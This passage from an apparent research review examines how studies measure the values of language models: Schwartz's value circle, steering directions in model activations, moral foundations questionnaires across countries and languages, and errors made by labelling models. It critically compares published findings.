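*Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) offers some evidence that differences between models follow the main oppositions in Schwartz's circle. It derives five factors from text written by models and correlates them with the models' scores on Schwartz's ten values. The risk-taking factor correlated positively with self-direction (0.60) and stimulation (0.58), and negatively with security (−0.78), conformity (−0.72) and tradition (−0.57), which matches the conflict between openness and conservation. The other main conflict, between self-transcendence and self-enhancement, was weaker. The social responsibility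 factor correlated at 0.65 with benevolence and −0.35 with power, but at almost exactly zero with achievement.

### Value directions inside the model

Researchers can also study a model's values without asking it to describe itself. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. To find a direction for benevolence, researchers average the activations for texts that express benevolence and subtract the average for texts that don't. Adding this direction to the activations while the model writes, a technique known as steering, should make its output more benevolent.

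In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) used 26,334 real questions from chatbot users to find two directions for each of Schwartz's ten values, one from answers written without special instructions and one from answers written under instructions to prioritise the value. They then extracted the axis common to both. Steering a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with the first kind of direction raised its PVQ rating of the target value by an average of 1.9 points on the six-point scale, and steering with the second kind raised it by 2.4. Directions derived from English text also worked in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean.

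In one layer of this model, two components explained 72.5% of the variance among the ten shared axes, so the axes lie mostly in a plane. Plotted on those components, the values clustered roughly into Schwartz's four higher-order groups. Because points in a plane don't have to form a circle, Han and colleagues measured how well the axes fit Schwartz's circle, with 1 as a perfect fit, and repeated the calculation with random directions.

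| Model | Four groups | Random directions | Ten values | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Four points are easy to fit to a square, so random directions already score above 0.5. Only the larger Qwen model did clearly better than random directions. For the ten values, the other two models scored barely higher than chance. All three models scored higher than they did with shuffled value labels, but this is weak evidence that the values form a full circle.

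In a later study, *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) found a clearer pattern. They used about 26,000 examples covering twenty values, Schwartz's nineteen plus objectivity. Each example paired an answer that expresses a value with a neutral answer to the same question. They subtracted the average of the twenty value directions from each direction, then compared the similarities between directions with those the circle predicts. The table shows the rank correlations for a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after instruction tuning.

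| Method | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Difference between averages | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Same, using sparse features | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Direction optimised to produce the chosen answers | 0.11 | 0.06 |

The sparse features come from a second network that breaks activations into simpler parts. Some of the structure may come from the data, since an argument can express several neighbouring values. When Abootorabi and colleagues used mostly examples with a single value, the correlations fell but remained statistically significant. Rewording all the examples did not change the overall result. Within the Qwen and Gemma families, larger models fitted the circle better.

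The structure also affected answers. Steering models towards one value with directions based on averages made them choose more answers expressing compatible values and fewer expressing opposing ones. Directions optimised for output changed the target value about as much but had less predictable effects on the others.

Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, reached a more negative conclusion. They had two small models answer a questionnaire on 17 values while playing 100 roles, and used a statistical method to infer which values influence which. The inferred network predicted the side effects of steering better than one that GPT-4o had drawn up from Schwartz's theory. In the smaller model, values that the inferred network marked as likely to change when the role changed did so 69% of the time, compared with 51% for GPT-4o's network.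 But Schwartz's theory doesn't claim that one value causes another, and the 17 values included social cynicism and breadth of interest, which aren't among his. The result is therefore better evidence about the quality of GPT-4o's network than about whether models follow Schwartz's circle.

### Why plain answers show so little structure

A language model can represent how values relate even if its questionnaire answers don't show it. To predict what a cautious, devout character will do next, a model has to associate tradition with security and separate it from stimulation. When given a questionnaire with no further instructions, the assistant is instead reporting where it places itself among these values. If its answers never vary, no correlations can be calculated from them, and if they vary at random, the correlations reflect noise.

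Value anchoring solves this by prompting the model to prioritise a different value in each run. Steering does much the same by changing the model's internal activations. The circle of values is much clearer in anchored answers than in the directions found by Han and colleagues, probably because a direction captures only part of what a model uses to produce an answer.

Instruction tuning may weaken the structure further. The tuned Qwen model fitted the circle less well than the untuned one with every method in the table, though this doesn't show which part of the tuning was responsible. Large differences in how readily models generate claims to an inner life also interfere with comparisons between them.

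Researchers could test this explanation by steering a model towards each value in turn, giving it the whole PVQ each time and mapping the answers. Abootorabi and colleagues came close, but they measured the effects with pairs of answers instead of a questionnaire. If the steered answers formed a circle and the same model's unsteered answers didn't, that would be good evidence that the structure is present but the questionnaire doesn't reveal it without steering.

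## What do moral foundations questionnaires show about language models?

Researchers mostly give language models moral foundations questionnaires to learn whose answers the models' answers resemble, rather than how the models' values are organised.

An early study, *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues, 2023), gave the MFQ-1 to Google's PaLM and four versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, all since replaced by newer models. The researchers put each question to a model 50 times and took the most common answer. They compared the model's scores on the five foundations with those of American students, Korean students and visitors to a research website, each group divided by political views. They measured distance as the sum of the differences on the five foundations, each scored from 0 to 5. PaLM was closest to Korean conservatives, at a distance of 0.90.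 Among the GPT-3 versions, DaVinci2 came closest to any human group, at 1.23 from conservative visitors to the website.

Prompts could shift these scores, but not always towards those of the group named in the prompt. When Abdulhai and colleagues told DaVinci2 that it was politically conservative, its scores moved further from those of human conservatives, because it gave fairness much less weight than they did. The researchers suggest that the model had learned a caricature of conservatism.

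The prompts also changed how much DaVinci2 offered to give in a conversation about charity. It offered $93 on average with no moral or political prompt, $145 when told it would sacrifice itself for its country, and $24 when told it was conservative. Abdulhai and colleagues take this as a sign that questionnaire scores are linked to behaviour. But the prompts changed both the scores and the donations, so the experiment can't show that a model's score without such a prompt predicts what it does.

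### Chinese and American models

China's government requires models made there to embed socialist values, so one might expect their answers to resemble those of Chinese people. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave the MFQ-2 to ten Chinese and ten American models, 20 times in each condition. They compared the models' average answers with those of 517 people in China and 515 in the United States. They first rescaled each respondent's ratings to the same average and spread, which removes most of the effect of a tendency to give high ratings. The similarity between two respondents then works like a correlation.

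All twenty models answered more like the Americans. The average gap in similarity was 0.175, and it did not differ significantly between Chinese and American models. Asking in the participants' own language raised similarity by only 0.017, and telling the model it came from their country raised it by 0.014.

Part of the gap comes from how much values vary within China. Even the average Chinese profile was slightly more similar to individual Americans than to individual Chinese participants. But the gap was much larger for every model than for that average profile.

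Care explains more of the gap than any other foundation. Leaving out its six items reduced the gap by about a third, while leaving out loyalty or authority widened it. Americans and models rated the care items highest, but Chinese participants gave them only average ratings. Haslett and colleagues think training models to be harmless may favour care, and the large share of English text online may also contribute. A simpler possibility is that any model that has learned to sound kind will readily agree with the care items, such as one about comforting people who are going through something hard.

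### Answering as someone from another country

A model's own answers may differ from those it can give when asked to answer as someone else. Münker (2025), in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, asked six open models to answer the MFQ-2 as people from 19 countries, with 50 samples for each model and country. He then measured how far the answers were from the human data behind the questionnaire.

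Larger models were not reliably closer to people. From the smaller to the larger model, the average distance fell from 3.49 to 1.04 in the Mistral family, but rose from 1.64 to 2.01 in the Llama family and from 0.82 to 1.14 in the Qwen family. Some single distances are above 4, the largest average difference possible on a scale from 1 to 5, so the figures are useful only for comparing models and countries.

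Münker's figures don't clearly support his conclusion that models represent Western countries better. The average distance was 1.42 for the five African countries, 1.57 for the five European ones and 1.85 for the five in Latin America. Japan had the largest distance, at 2.97. A possible reason appears in the table, which sets some of these distances beside the average rating that people in each country gave across all six foundations.

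| Country | Average human rating | Llama 3.3 70B | Mistral 123B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 4.18 | 1.26 | 0.35 | 1.42 | 4.79 |
| Nigeria | 3.91 | 1.19 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 3.74 |
| New Zealand | 3.22 | 2.49 | 1.35 | 0.93 | 2.00 |
| Japan | 2.73 | 4.34 | 2.82 | 1.92 | 1.71 |

The large Llama and Mistral models did worst where people gave low ratings, and the small Mistral model did worst where people gave high ones. We would expect this if the two large models rate nearly everything high and the small Mistral model rates nearly everything low, whichever country they are asked to represent. The small Qwen model had the best average and did best in the middle of the range. Much of the distance may therefore measure how high a model's ratings are rather than how well it reproduces a country's moral views. Centring the scores would have separated these two effects,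 but Münker did not do this.

Some models also flattened the differences between countries. The small Llama model's answers varied less across countries than people's did, especially on authority and loyalty. The small Mistral model's answers changed significantly with nationality on only 2 of the 36 items. But the small Qwen model's answers changed significantly on 34, so not all language models flatten these differences, though some of those changes may have been in the wrong direction.

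In the largest comparison, *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?*, Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026) had GPT models estimate how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer, then checked the estimates against answers from 90,802 people. The models were more accurate about Western societies and stereotyped others, especially those in the Middle East. According to the fuller paper, *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, the models tended to overestimate care and underestimate purity. This tests what models know about countries, so it is only weak evidence of the values in their own answers. But Haslett and colleagues also found an excess of care when models answered for themselves.

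### Personas built from cultural traits

In *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) specified ten traits, including religiosity, national pride and trust in others, instead of naming a country and leaving the model to fill in the rest. They created a persona for every combination of trait levels, 93,312 in all, and had a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model answer the MFQ-2 as each one.

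Average loyalty rose from 2.77 for personas with no national pride to 4.61 for very proud ones. Average purity rose from 2.55 for personas who considered religion not at all important to 4.09 for those who considered it quite important. Care varied much less. Across the traits most closely tied to care, the lowest average for any level was 4.14, among personas who put economic and physical security first. Japanese respondents in the human data averaged 3.03 on care.

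Greco and colleagues read this as a sign that care, equality and proportionality vary little with culture, while the binding foundations vary a lot. Some of the link is built in, though, because several loyalty items are about one's country, and a persona described as very proud of its nation has been told roughly how to answer them. The personas agreed fairly well with human answers to the World Values Survey, but the researchers did not compare the foundation scores with real national averages. The study therefore shows that the model follows a description consistently, but not that the resulting profiles match those of real people with these traits.

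### The language of the prompt

Changing the language of the questionnaire changes models' scores, but doesn't reliably bring them closer to the scores of people who speak that language. Haslett and colleagues cite an earlier test in which models from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral rated care, loyalty and purity higher in Western languages such as English and French than in Chinese or Japanese. By contrast, people's purity scores tend to be higher in countries culturally distant from the United States.

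Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, gave the original questionnaire to open models in six languages, using several wordings of the prompt. Care scores were fairly high in most languages. In Hindi, purity scored clearly higher than the other foundations, while in Chinese all five scores were similar and fairly high. These results still come from an earlier set of languages, and the researchers plan to update them, so the details may change.

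Farid and colleagues put these results in an appendix and treat them only as a complementary diagnostic, because a model's direct answers to a psychological questionnaire can depend on the prompt and may not reflect stable values. They rely more on the models' decisions about moral dilemmas. On dilemmas judged by speakers of each language, the models agreed with those speakers most in English, with an average F1 score of 0.75, and least in Hindi, at 0.32.

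The researchers also tested whether people's MFQ-2 foundation scores predicted the models' decisions on the same dilemmas. Care scores were not a significant predictor in any of the six languages. This is a weak test of the models' values, because the prompts did not describe the people who had judged the dilemmas.

### Is the model answering the question?

All these comparisons assume that a model responds to the meaning of the items, and invalid answers are easy to miss when they are numbers. Nunes, Almeida and colleagues studied GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 but had to leave out Gemini Pro and Llama 2 because those models did not give valid results.

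In *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, Andersen and Dichas (2026) gave a Norwegian version of the MFQ-1 to six open models and compared the results with those of 1,282 Norwegians. The questionnaire checks for attention with two control items, one that attentive people rate low and one that they rate high. About 92% of the Norwegians passed this check. Three models failed it, including two built specifically for Norwegian, yet their average scores were close to the Norwegian ones. Judged by averages alone, these models would have seemed well matched to Norway.

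A fourth model, Qwen3-8B, passed 99% of the time with the scale in its usual order but only 30% with the order reversed. It seems to have been responding to the position of the numbers. Only Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen3-14B passed with both orders.

Andersen and Dichas then added a persona describing an adult Norwegian on a survey panel, with a moderate moral outlook typical of the country. They measured distance from the Norwegian average with the squared Mahalanobis distance, which counts a gap for less in directions where Norwegians themselves differ a lot:

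d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the model's five scores, μ is the Norwegian averages and Σ describes how the scores vary and covary among Norwegians.

| Model | d² without persona | d² with persona | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 3.65 | 2.05 | 44% |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.26 | 2.37 | 62% |
| Qwen3-8B (usual scale order only) | 11.59 | 2.69 | 77% |

The reductions are large, but the distances need a benchmark. For individual Norwegians, d² averages about 5, because its average over a population always equals the number of scores. Gemma was closer to the Norwegian average than a typical Norwegian is even without the persona, and all three models were with it. The persona therefore helps a model imitate the average Norwegian, but not necessarily reproduce the range of views in Norway.

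The persona also raised Qwen3-8B's pass rate on the reversed scale from 30% to 98%. Andersen and Dichas conclude that, for some models, the questionnaire may not measure anything stable unless the prompt gives the model a persona.

Steering the activations worked less well. The researchers made a direction from one pair of sentences about loyalty and betrayal and added it to Gemma's activations. On a scale from 6 to 36, loyalty rose by 5.7 points, but authority rose by 8.4 and purity by 5.9. Subtracting the direction, which should push the model towards betrayal, cut Gemma's distance from the Norwegian average from 5.42 to 1.87, mainly by lowering its very high scores for care and fairness. A score close to the human average is therefore poor evidence that a model shares people's moral concerns. The researchers used only one pair of sentences and one layer, so better directions might separate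 the foundations.

### What does the MFQ-2 add?

The newer questionnaire scores equality and proportionality separately, and the personas of Greco and colleagues show why this can matter for a model. The table groups the personas by whether they put economic and physical security first (materialist) or not (postmaterialist). The last column roughly approximates a single fairness score.

| Persona | Equality | Proportionality | Average of the two |
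|---|---|---|---|
| Materialist | 1.81 | 4.82 | 3.32 |
| Mixed | 2.44 | 4.51 | 3.48 |
| Postmaterialist | 2.76 | 4.19 | 3.48 |

The average of the equality and proportionality scores barely changes because the two move in opposite directions. Among people in the 19 nations surveyed with the MFQ-2, the two scores were usually weakly and positively related. The model may be treating equality and proportionality as opposite ends of a political debate. Researchers could not have noticed this with the MFQ-1, which has a single fairness score, and they would miss it again if they merged the two MFQ-2 scores, as Farid and colleagues did in their analysis of the dilemmas.

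The MFQ-2 also comes with human data from many more countries. Abdulhai and colleagues could compare their models only with Americans, Koreans and website visitors. But the national averages are not equally trustworthy for every foundation. *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) estimates foundation scores from the World Values Survey and compares them with the MFQ-2 averages in 15 countries. Loyalty, authority and purity matched closely, with rank correlations of at least 0.84. The other foundations matched weakly or even negatively, so the researchers dropped them. The method may have caused the mismatch, since a panel of language models decided how the survey questions related to the foundations. Still, any claim that a model puts too much weight on care, compared with people in a given country, depends on which human data one trusts.

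The MFQ-2 is worse suited to models in one respect, because its 36 items include no control items like those that half the models failed in the Norwegian study. Researchers would have to add their own, along with some reverse-worded items to detect agreement bias.

Neither questionnaire can establish that the foundations exist in a model. Haslett and colleagues, Münker, and Greco and colleagues all grouped the items as they are grouped for people. Andersen and Dichas asked each question in a new conversation, so they could not check whether answers to different items go together. There are hints that the foundations are not separate. Abdulhai and colleagues found no prompt that raised DaVinci2's fairness score without also raising its care score. But care and fairness also correlate among the Norwegians, at 0.61, so this result alone doesn't show that the model differs from people.

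A proper test would collect complete sets of answers from many models, or from many personas played by one model, and check whether six factors fit better than one. With many models, agreement bias could produce a single factor, and with personas, the six factors might only reflect the descriptions in the prompts. Even a good fit would need support from what the models write when they aren't asked about their morals.

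## How much of what models say do human taxonomies capture?

Instead of giving a model a questionnaire, researchers can sort what it writes into the categories of a human taxonomy. There are usually thousands of texts, so a second language model does the sorting by marking which values from a list each text expresses. The resulting profile depends on the labelling model as well as on the texts and the list.

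### Morals from the same stories

*Lessons Without Borders?* (Wu and Piper, 2026) compared the lessons that people and models draw from the same stories. Wu and Piper took Wikipedia plot summaries of 14 novels, each from a country with a different main language, and machine-translated every summary into all 14 languages. For each story in each language, three people and two models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each wrote a short moral, giving 588 morals by people and 392 by models. The two models then separately labelled every moral with whichever of Schwartz's ten values it expressed.

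The table combines the two models' morals. The "four commonest values" are security, self-direction, benevolence and universalism.

| | People's morals, GPT-4o labels | Models' morals, GPT-4o labels | People's morals, Gemini labels | Models' morals, Gemini labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit none of the ten values | 35.9% | 2.6% | 4.8% | 0.1% |
| Average number of values | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
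| Express security | 17% | 34% | 65% | 72% |
| Labels that go to the four commonest values | 73% | 85% | 67% | 74% |

Schwartz devised his values to describe people, but they fitted the morals that models wrote better than the morals that people wrote, whichever model did the labelling. Many of the people's morals are remarks about how life goes, such as "Fate always finds you" or "Even experienced detectives can make mistakes." The models more often named something worth pursuing, as in "The pursuit of truth and inner freedom requires courage." So a taxonomy may cover nearly everything a model writes only because the model states its values explicitly, in familiar words.

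The size of the gap depends on the labeller. With GPT-4o's labels, more than a third of people's morals fall outside the taxonomy, but with Gemini's fewer than one in twenty do. The two labellers agreed on 85.3% of their yes/no decisions. GPT-4o applied about 11% of all possible labels and Gemini about 26%, a difference large enough to account for nearly all the disagreement. Gemini seems to mark a value as present on less evidence. A claim such as "the models' morals express security twice as often as people's" is true with GPT-4o's labels but false with Gemini's.

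Comparisons of relative importance are more consistent across the two sets of labels. In both, the models concentrated more than people did on the four most common values and expressed power and hedonism less often. Wu and Piper also list achievement among the values that models neglect, but with Gemini's labels both models expressed it more often than people did.

Filtering the human morals may have widened the gap. About 12% were replaced because they resembled AI text, and this would also have removed some that people had written themselves in a similar style.

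The labelling prompt came from *MoVa*, which reports an average F1 score of 0.44 against human labels of Schwartz's values in American arguments. That is better than a model trained for the task, but far from perfect. The prompt also found more than one value in 17 of the 40 items in the PVQ, Schwartz's questionnaire. For example, it linked an item about curiosity to both self-direction and stimulation. If Schwartz's own items don't each fit a single value, ordinary sentences are unlikely to.

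### Which values labellers confuse

Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, tested 20 models on 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of the ten values. They chose texts on which two other models had already agreed, so these were relatively clear cases. The models' first choice was right 68.3% of the time, and the right value was among their top three 89.2% of the time. People found the task hard too. The two annotators who judged each text picked the same value only 62.4% of the time. But ambiguous texts don't explain most of the models' errors, because accuracy rose only to 70.6% on the 611 texts where both annotators confirmed the expected value.

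About half the errors went to a neighbouring value on the circle, twice the share expected by chance, as Schwartz's theory predicts. But several of the errors ran mostly in one direction.

| Value expressed | Labelled as | How often | Reverse error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |

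When researchers add up labels, errors in both directions partly cancel out, but one-way errors don't. Suppose a chatbot writes 100 texts that express universalism and 100 that express benevolence. The models recognised universalism 47.5% of the time and mislabelled it as benevolence 29.5% of the time. They recognised benevolence 81.8% of the time and mislabelled it as universalism 2.9% of the time. At those rates, they would label about 50 of the 200 texts as universalism (47.5 + 2.9) and 111 as benevolence (81.8 + 29.5). The chatbot would seem to express kindness towards friends about twice as often as justice for everyone, even though it expressed both equally often.

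The errors also distort the shares of the higher-order values. Openness to change, including hedonism, made up 30% of the test texts but 35% of the models' labels. Conservation's share was 3.0 percentage points lower in the labels than in the texts, and self-transcendence's was 1.8 points lower.

Researchers could measure a labeller's error rates and correct for them, but the rates differ greatly between models. One Qwen model labelled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence, while the best labeller, Gemma 4 26B, labelled 85.9% of all the texts correctly. The rates may also depend on the language and the prompt, which in this study listed the values without defining them. Comparing two chatbots with the same labeller is safer than interpreting either chatbot's profile alone, because both profiles contain similar errors.

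### Lists made from what models write

Other researchers have built new lists from models' own words. In *Beyond Human Norms*, Biedma, Yi and colleagues (2024) asked more than 30 models for words that describe their values. They varied the settings that control randomness, which gave them 525 "respondents". They grouped the resulting 197 distinct terms by how often they appeared together and how similar their meanings were, which produced three dimensions: competence (accuracy, efficiency), character (empathy, kindness) and integrity (fairness, transparency).

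Base models, which are trained to predict text but not instruction-tuned, gave a much more varied list of 564 terms. One base model listed family, happiness, money, faith and friends, while a tuned model listed confidentiality, competence, integrity, objectivity and respect. The base models' terms formed four groups that Biedma and colleagues liken to Schwartz's higher-order values. However, GPT-4 named the groups, and its training data probably included his theory.

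Asking models to name their values is a form of self-report, which matched people's ratings poorly in Contreras's study of 25 models. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* sorted the terms from the 2024 study under Schwartz's ten values and found that the terms that appeared together mostly contradicted his circle. Words in the same list needn't express compatible values, which undermines the earlier claim that competence and character don't conflict in models the way achievement and benevolence do in people.

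The psycho-lexical researchers instead extracted 123 values from text that models had written in answer to other questions. They then asked 33 models for advice on 123 dilemmas, using 21 prompts, and measured how strongly each answer expressed each value. A statistical method that combines related values gave the five factors that partly followed the main oppositions in Schwartz's circle. The table shows the Schwartz value that correlates most strongly with each factor.

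| Factor | Typical values | Closest Schwartz value |
|---|---|---|
| Social responsibility | Equity, empathy, teamwork | Benevolence, 0.65 |
| Risk-taking | Challenge, boldness, adventure | Security, −0.78 |
| Rule-following | Realism, order, responsibility | Security, 0.62 |
| Self-competence | Confidence, impact, proactivity | Achievement, 0.66 |
| Rationality | Objectivity, evidence, logic | Universalism, 0.47 |

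The similarities to Schwartz's values come partly from the prompts, because 19 of the 21 used value anchoring with one of his refined values. Rationality is more interesting because no prompt mentioned it. Its weak match with all ten values could mean that models differ from people, or that Schwartz's list is incomplete, as Spranger's knowledge-seeking type also suggests.

The five factors described the models' answers better than Schwartz's values did, but neither described them well. The CFI was 0.68 for the five factors, 0.56 for Schwartz's four higher-order values and 0.23 for his ten, all far below the conventional minimum of 0.90. The researchers also checked coverage on 512 real chatbot conversations. Schwartz's ten values applied to 93% of them and the 123 values to all of them, but the labeller applied labels liberally, giving the average conversation 47.6 of the 123.

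The largest list comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. For *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) started with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for subjective judgement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each one and named the values that Claude's replies showed, such as "personal agency" when Claude suggested that an unhappy employee reshape their role. This produced 3,307 values, which the researchers grouped into five categories.

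| Category | Share of all values expressed | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Practical | 31.4% | Efficiency, quality, getting things done |
| Epistemic | 22.2% | Rigour, logic, sound knowledge |
| Social | 21.4% | Relationships, community, respect |
| Protective | 13.9% | Safety, ethics, preventing harm |
| Personal | 11.1% | Autonomy, growth, self-expression |

The researchers had asked for five categories in advance, so the number is not a finding. Huang and colleagues think all of Schwartz's values have an equivalent somewhere in the list. They match stimulation, for example, to curiosity and playfulness. But few human taxonomies have a place for values like logical coherence, and practical and epistemic values together make up more than half of the total. Someone using Schwartz's categories would have to force these into achievement or self-direction, or leave them out.

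### Hedonism, family and bravery

It is unclear what some human categories would mean for a model. Huang and colleagues doubt that a score for "valuing hedonism" helps us understand how a model behaves. Biedma and colleagues found that hedonism, tradition, loyalty and sanctity had little relevance for the models they tested, which they attributed to the models' lack of personal, cultural and religious experience.

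Some categories of human values can make sense for the advice a model gives but not for how the model itself acts. Morality-as-cooperation, for instance, derives family values from shared genes and bravery from contests between rivals. A model has no relatives and no body to injure, but it can still advise people about family and bravery.

| Category | In the model's own conduct | In its advice |
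|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Unclear, unless models can enjoy things | Suggesting the more enjoyable of two jobs |
| Family | No counterpart | Encouraging someone to look after a parent |
| Bravery | At most, disagreeing with an angry user | Encouraging someone to report a dangerous employer |
| Property | Not spending a user's money without permission | Telling someone to return a lost wallet |

Biedma and colleagues measured values by having models finish sentences about themselves, such as "My greatest worry is", so it isn't surprising that hedonism hardly appeared. The psycho-lexical researchers looked at models' advice and found hedonism there, for example in the view that art should bring joy. Human taxonomies therefore suit a model's advice better than its conduct, and a profile that mixes the two is hard to interpret.

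A third kind of text belongs to neither column because it expresses a value the user chose. When Claude writes a prayer on request, for example, religious devotion clearly shapes the text, but the reviewers who checked the Anthropic data found it hard to decide whether to count it as one of Claude's values. A high score for tradition could therefore mean only that many users ask for prayers.

### Will the models' lists last?

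The three lists made from models' words all include competence, concern for others and some form of rule-keeping or ethics. But they aren't fully independent, since the psycho-lexical study's starting material included 745 terms from the 2024 study. They also mostly describe chat assistants. Huang and colleagues note that many of Claude's values fit its training aims of being helpful, honest and harmless. Models trained towards other aims would probably produce different lists, just as the base models' list differed from that of the tuned ones.

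The newest model in any of the three studies is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025. Eight of its ten most common values were also in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's top ten, which suggests some stability between versions. Claude 3 Opus, an older model, seemed quite different. It strongly resisted users' values in 9.5% of conversations, compared with 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 2.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But people used Opus more for academic papers and fiction. In creative writing alone, Opus resisted users' values slightly less often than the newer models, so part of the difference came from what users asked for.

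Practical and epistemic values may likewise be prominent because of the setting rather than anything peculiar to AI. Huang and colleagues also recorded the values that users stated in the same conversations. The ten most common were authenticity, efficiency, clarity, professionalism, directness, thoroughness, clear communication, accuracy, simplicity and precision. Nearly all concern the quality of work or writing, and none is close to hedonism, family or bravery. The comparison is rough, because the researchers counted only values that users stated outright, and more than half the conversations contained none. Still, a list of the values people express to chatbots would probably differ from Schwartz's as much as Claude's does.

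## Should AI be compared with shared structure or with shared priorities?

Each of the three claims about universality gives researchers a standard to compare a model's value profile with. They can ask whether the model and people treat the same values as compatible or conflicting (structure), whether the model ranks values as most people do (priorities), or whether it approves of the conduct that most societies on record approve of (prevalence).

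A model can match people by one of these yardsticks but not the other. Suppose researchers ask three invented models, Aster, Birch and Cedar, to rate six values from 0 to 7. They then prompt each model to care more about stimulation and record how its ratings change. According to the circle, achievement and universalism should rise with stimulation, power and benevolence should fall, and tradition should fall most. The table shows each model's first ratings, with the changes in brackets, and the averages that Schwartz and Bardi reported for adults in 13 nations.

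| Value | People's average | Predicted change | Aster | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulation | 3.08 | +2 | 3 (+2) | 3 (+2) | 2 (+1) |
| Achievement | 3.85 | +1 | 5 (+1) | 4 (0) | 3 (0) |
| Power | 2.35 | −1 | 6 (−1) | 2 (+1) | 4 (+1) |
| Tradition | 2.85 | −2 | 5 (−2) | 3 (+1) | 6 (+1) |
| Benevolence | 4.72 | −1 | 3 (−1) | 5 (+1) | 5 (0) |
| Universalism | 4.42 | +1 | 2 (+1) | 4 (+1) | 2 (0) |

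The researchers also ask the models for advice on situations involving six of Curry and colleagues' seven cooperative morals. They leave out fairness, the only one that Curry's team did not find in more than half of the 60 societies it studied. Aster approves of deference and property, Birch approves of family, group loyalty and reciprocity, and Cedar approves of all six.

| Yardstick | Aster | Birch | Cedar |
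|---|---|---|---|
| Structure: correlation with the predicted changes | 1.00 | 0.20 | −0.24 |
| Priorities: correlation with people's average ratings | −0.72 | 0.96 | −0.18 |
| Prevalence: recorded morals approved, of six | 2 | 3 | 6 |

Aster ranks power first and still fits the circle perfectly, because the circle describes which values conflict, and a person can prioritise any of them. Birch ranks the values much as people do, but pushing it towards novelty makes it rate almost everything higher, including tradition. Cedar approves of all six morals on the list but ranks universalism joint last, which is possible because none of the six concerns strangers.

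Structure is mainly useful for describing a model, because it shows whether the model's scores mean the same as a person's. It is a poor target, since a ruthless model can have the same structure as people. Priorities are better for comparing models with each other or with a population, provided that all respondents answer the same questions in the same setting.

### 106 models and 95,000 people

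The largest comparison of priorities is *Do LLMs Have Values?* by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026). They gave 106 models 242 questions from the World Values Survey, each in 625 imagined situations that varied economic pressure, social norms, risk and hierarchy. They then converted the models' answers, and those of about 95,000 people who took the survey between 2017 and 2022, into scores on Schwartz's ten values.

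Most models were further from even the closest country than the two most different countries were from each other (0.484). This distance combines the difference between two groups' averages with the difference in how widely their members vary. Differences in averages accounted for about 92% of the squared distance between models and countries. Of 21 representative models, 11 also varied less than any country's population.

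A model outside the range of national averages may still resemble many individuals. Zhang and colleagues report a typical distance of 0.527 between people, which is more than the distance between any two countries. However, the leading commercial models were a little under 1 from the worldwide average. The researchers also sorted people into five groups, and the centre of the most extreme group was 0.69 from that average. Some smaller models were much closer, including one from the Hunyuan family at 0.41.

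The small variation within each model is less surprising, because a country's variation comes from thousands of different people, while a model's comes from putting the same model in different situations. One person answering in 625 imagined situations would probably also vary less than a country.

The weakest part of the study is how it maps survey questions to Schwartz's values. Five language models, four of which were also being tested, decided by majority vote which values each question measured. For a question about how important friends are in life, all five chose stimulation and conformity. None chose benevolence, the value that concerns people one is close to. The researchers treat this unanimity as a sign of high confidence, but models trained on similar text can make the same mistake.

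This mapping made universalism, power and conformity people's top three values, which is strange because power came last in the pan-cultural ranking. The study is also inconsistent about its largest group of people, 37% of the sample. In the text, they are high in stimulation and self-direction, but in a table their leading values are power, universalism and conformity.

The mapping also makes the models' profiles hard to interpret. Stimulation ranked first in nine of the twelve leading commercial models, and Zhang and colleagues liken this pattern to a rare human type drawn to challenge and power. But a model that says friends are very important gains points for stimulation, so the high scores may partly reflect warmth rather than thrill-seeking. *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* shows a safer procedure, checking such a mapping against questionnaire data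 and dropping the categories that don't match.

The study shows that these models answer the survey differently from national populations. The gap might be smaller if people and models had been scored the same way, since the study's stated formula is an average for people and a signed sum for models. The study offers little evidence about which of Schwartz's values the models put first.

### Comparing models with each other

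*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) compares models only with each other, which avoids the problem of matching them to populations. Its benchmark has 224 short scenarios, each with two acceptable courses of action. It uses two dimensions from Inglehart and Welzel's research on cultural change instead of Schwartz's values. One runs from sacred to secular values, and the other from obedience to emancipation, which covers autonomy, choice, equality and having a voice. A model's score is the proportion of times it picks the secular or emancipative option.

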